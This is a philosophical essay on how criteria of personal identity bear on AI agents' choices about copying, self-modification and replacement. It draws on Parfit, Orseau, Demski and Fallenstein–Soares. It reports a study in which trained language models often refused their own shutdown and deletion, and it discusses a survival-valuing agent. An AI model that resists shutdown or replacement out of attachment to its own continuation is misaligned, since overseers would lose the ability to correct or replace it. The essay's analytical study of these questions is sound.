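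A paperclip maximiser would see no such difference. If it could make one paperclip a day by staying and two a day by copying itself, it should copy itself, because the original's short life does not reduce the total. A refusal therefore shows whose rewards an agent's utility function counts only if the function counts some agent's rewards. Orseau accepts the link between identity and planning, writing that "the agent's identity is defined by how it plans its future". If an agent plans only for paperclips, this definition does not identify any particular later agent as the same agent.

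AIXI accepts the copying deal as soon as R is noticeably above R′, because it never expects to be the copy that gets deleted. Orseau gives a human version in which someone duplicates a sleeper every night, and one copy wakes in a blue room while the other dies painlessly in a red one. After a thousand nights, the survivor remembers waking only in the blue room, but this is no evidence of safety because any survivor would have the same memories.

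### Agent-moments and trust

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent over time as a collection of agent-moments that we group into a single identity. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications. If the paperclip machine could change only the colour of a staple maker, it would trust the staple maker in this sense, because changing the colour would not lead to more paperclips.

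The two agent-moments need not belong to the same agent over time. Demski and colleagues apply the definition to people who must decide whether to trust an AI system, and to AI systems that should be content to let people make their own decisions, including decisions to shut the system down.

An agent may not trust its later self, even if the two are the same agent. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal agent would prefer to change what it will do later, even though its hardware, code, utility function and decision procedure may all stay the same in the meantime.

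Much of the paper looks for conditions under which an agent has no reason to modify its later moments. It studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one theorem, the agent needs to know only that the same decision rule will select its later actions, not what those actions will be. The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change only one response, and the agent has to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

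An agent's trust in a successor is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify giving way to it. Suppose the paperclip machine would make 1,000 more paperclips if it kept running. One possible successor would make 800, and no available change to its program would raise that number, so the machine trusts it but shouldn't die to make room for it. Another would make 1,500, or 1,600 with a small correction. The machine doesn't trust this one, because it would prefer to correct it, but should give way to it even if nobody ever makes the correction.

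To decide whether to trust a successor, a machine compares it with other versions of that successor, but to decide whether to die, it compares the successor with its own future self. It therefore also has to predict how it would act later, and it may predict that it would do worse than the successor. For example, the AGI that feared a hidden virus had more reason to trust a well-tested, unrelated agent with its new goals than to trust itself.

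### Parfit on what matters

Parfit imagines a Teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the state of every cell, then builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people think the traveller arrives on Mars, while others think the traveller dies and is replaced by the replica. Parfit argues that once we know all the facts about the body and the psychological links between the traveller and the replica, there is nothing left to find out about what happened.

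Parfit imagines a range of operations that replace between none and all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If the patient would survive having no cells replaced but not having all of them replaced, there should be a point in between where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Parfit finds this hard to believe. In some middle cases, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether an audio system is the same one after its owner has replaced half the components. We can decide to call it the same system if the new parts cost less than half the original price, but we wouldn't have discovered anything by doing so.

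Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter rationally or morally.
3. So personal identity can't be what matters.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects to the second premise. He argues that the lower-level facts may matter because they add up to a person's survival, even if they don't matter in themselves. He adds that if everything consists in facts about particles, and those facts don't matter in themselves, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replies that his argument applies only where the higher-level fact is a matter of how we use words. In his view, someone who knew how all the particles in a body moved, and understood our concepts, still couldn't work out every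 important fact about the person.

Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, also defends an argument from division. If surgeons moved half of someone's brain into an empty skull and destroyed the other half, Parfit claims that the resulting person would be the original. If they instead moved each half into a different skull, the original would have the same intrinsic relation to each resulting person as in the single transplant. That relation can't be identity, because one person can't be identical to two different people. If the relation is what makes the single transplant worth having, then identity is not what matters.

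Parfit thinks psychological connectedness and continuity matter most. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Can you be selfish without a self?*, define connectedness as direct links, such as memories, lasting desires and character traits, and continuity as a series of stages, each strongly linked to the next. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) extends this approach to AI. On its account, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting the original after it has moved need not frustrate those interests. If the copies have since diverged, the possible harm grows with the difference between them. The paper allows an exception for an agent committed to the survival of one particular copy.

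Expected utility theory also allows an agent to care about identity for its own sake. A utility function can rank outcomes by whether a particular serial number survives, and an agent that maximises it breaks no rule of the theory. Parfit would call this concern irrational, like caring less about pain that falls on a Tuesday, but his view goes beyond what the theory requires.

### If every change makes a new agent

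On a stricter view, any change replaces an agent with another, so an agent that modifies itself never survives. Holden Karnofsky goes further in *What counts as death?*, arguing that a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality, relationships and projects. He wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, but he thinks ordinary death would be bad because nobody would be left to continue those projects.

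On this view, bending another piece of wire ends the paperclip machine just as pressing the button does. The two actions differ in what happens afterwards, which is all the machine values, so its choice stays the same. But an agent that values only its own existence would have no reason to prefer any action to any other, because nothing it did could prolong its existence.

Treating two machines as the same agent if they are similar enough would allow for small changes, but similarity can't be identity. If A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C, whereas A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C. Suppose the machine's goal is a weighted mix of paperclips and staples, and two machines count as the same agent if their weights differ by no more than five percentage points. If the technician moves one point from paperclips to staples each night, the machine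 counts as the same agent each morning as the day before, but after 100 nights a pure paperclip maker has become a pure staple maker. A designer could still use similarity to measure how far an agent has changed.

### Identity relative to something fixed

Perrier represents a criterion of identity by an operation Π, which a system's updates U preserve if UΠ = ΠU. The full account adds an operation D, which distinguishes the system's features from one another, and an operation R, which produces the system's description of itself. The system has unconditional identity if some non-trivial Π satisfies

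UΠ = ΠU, DΠ = ΠD and RΠ = ΠR

An agent's identity is "supplemental" when it holds only relative to some structure that an observer treats as fixed. For ordinary software, people supply that structure from outside, through version histories and deployment records.

Perrier focuses mainly on systems that can rewrite the tests by which they recognise themselves. A rover might identify itself by its code, then install a patch that makes it identify itself by its goal. The patched rover is a new agent by the code test but the same agent by the goal test. If the rover splits into two, both may pass the same test, and Perrier argues that only a rule from outside the system could then determine which is the original.

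If updating the system (U) and distinguishing its features (D) give different results in a different order, so that UD ≠ DU, then any Π that commutes with both must also commute with UD − DU. A suitable Π could still exist, so the mathematics doesn't show that such identity is always relative. For example, a rover that rewrites all its tests might still never alter its serial number. But someone would have to decide that the serial number makes it the same rover, and the six criteria show how much depends on such a decision.

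### When identity drops out of the choice

An outcome includes every fact about which machine has which parts, program and history. A criterion of identity classifies a later machine, based on those facts, as the same agent or a different one. If the utility function doesn't use that classification, changing the criterion doesn't change the utility of any outcome. It doesn't change the probabilities either, because reclassifying a machine doesn't affect what it will do. Each action therefore has the same expected utility under every criterion, and the agent makes the same choice.

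A machine that maximises paperclips should accept replacement by a new model that is expected to make more of them, whether or not anyone regards the new model as the same machine.

Fallenstein and Soares use a model in which this is easy to see. An action a, which may include a self-modification, has the expected utility

EU(a) = P(∗) × U∗ + Σ P(o′) × U(o′, π′(o′))

Here o′ runs over the possible next observations, and π′ is the policy that will respond to them. The symbol ∗ stands for the agent no longer working as something that observes and acts, which includes its destruction, and U∗ is the expected utility in that case. If an upgrade has a 10% chance of wrecking the paperclip machine, leaving enough scrap for 200 paperclips, and otherwise lets it make 1,200, the upgrade is worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,100 paperclips in expectation. π′ affects this value only through what it does,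 whether it is the old policy, an edited one or a stranger's.

When an agent's utility function refers to the agent itself, the criterion for being the same agent can determine what it chooses. Suppose a chess robot would win 100 more games in its present body, or 300 if engineers moved its program to a new one. If "my wins" means wins by this body, moving is worth 0 and the robot should refuse. If it means wins by this program, moving is worth 300 and the robot should accept. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has such a criterion in its utility function, which gives it a point only while its original code is running.

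An agent that values only what happens after its own death may also depend on a criterion of identity, because "its own death" refers to the agent. Suppose the orchard machine can move its program to a new body and scrap the old one. If its utility function identifies it by the old body's serial number, it should move on the first day. Every harvest then comes after its death, and the program can keep improving the orchard for the full century, yielding 10,950 tonnes in total. If the function identifies the machine by its program, moving isn't death, and its best option is to destroy every copy of the program after 20 years, yielding 6,400 tonnes. The forestry machine doesn't need such a criterion, because its utility function counts the trees standing after year 50, whether or not the machine has died.

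*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when trainers change the criterion. Hao and Ho trained five language models on dialogues that defined "I" in different ways and specified when "I" would end. The dialogues expressed no wish to survive. They then asked whether each model would approve a proposal to shut down its current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute.

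| What "I" referred to | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No added definition | 47% | 58% |
| The model's weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something a copy could share usually accepted the copy, while those that identified with the running process almost always refused. The models were answering hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results suggest that a definition of "I" can affect a model's stated choices even when the training text attaches no value to survival, but they don't show that the models maximise a utility function.

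Identity also matters to a rule against self-modification, as the agent with the button in the US illustrates, and to descriptions of what happened. Overvold's account of self-interest, for instance, depends on when an agent has ceased to exist. A description can affect the choice indirectly, through other people. Suppose an upgrade would raise the paperclip machine's output from 1,000 to 1,200, but a supplier would regard the upgraded machine as a new one and cancel a contract worth 300 paperclips. The machine should refuse the upgrade because of the supplier's reaction, which would reduce output just as much if the supplier were wrong about identity.

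### Predicting later choices

Identity might still affect the agent's probability estimates. Before the forestry machine plants saplings, it has to estimate whether anything will water them next month. It normally predicts that it will do this itself, and that prediction seems to require identifying which later chooser will be the forestry machine. AIXI plans by assuming that its future choices will be the best ones available, so someone has to specify which future choices are its own. If planning requires this information, identity matters even to an agent whose utility depends only on trees.

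However, the machine needs to predict what each later chooser will do. Having the same code or goals is good evidence of that, but a separate machine can have them too. The saplings will do equally well whether a copy, a neighbour or a sprinkler on a timer waters them.

An example from Demski and colleagues makes the point precisely. An agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. Two greens bring $10, two reds bring $5, and a mixed pair brings nothing. If the agent treats the other choice as independent and thinks it is green with probability p, then

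green is worth 10p, and red is worth 5 × (1 − p)

so it should choose green if p is above one-third. If the money goes to planting trees, the calculation is the same when a stranger makes the other choice.

The objection has more force when nothing distinguishes the two occasions. The same policy must then give the same response both times, so an updateless agent can treat its decision as settling both choices, and it picks green. Even here, the agent needs to know only how similar the two decisions are, not whether the other chooser is numerically identical to it. An exact copy in another country, with the same observations, would also make the same choice. The same agent may respond differently if it knows it is on its second try, because that knowledge is a different observation.

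Relying on a later self without predicting what it will do can prevent an agent from achieving its goal. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is safe, because its self at the next moment will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. But each later self runs the same code in the same situation, so it also decides to wait, and the button is never pressed.
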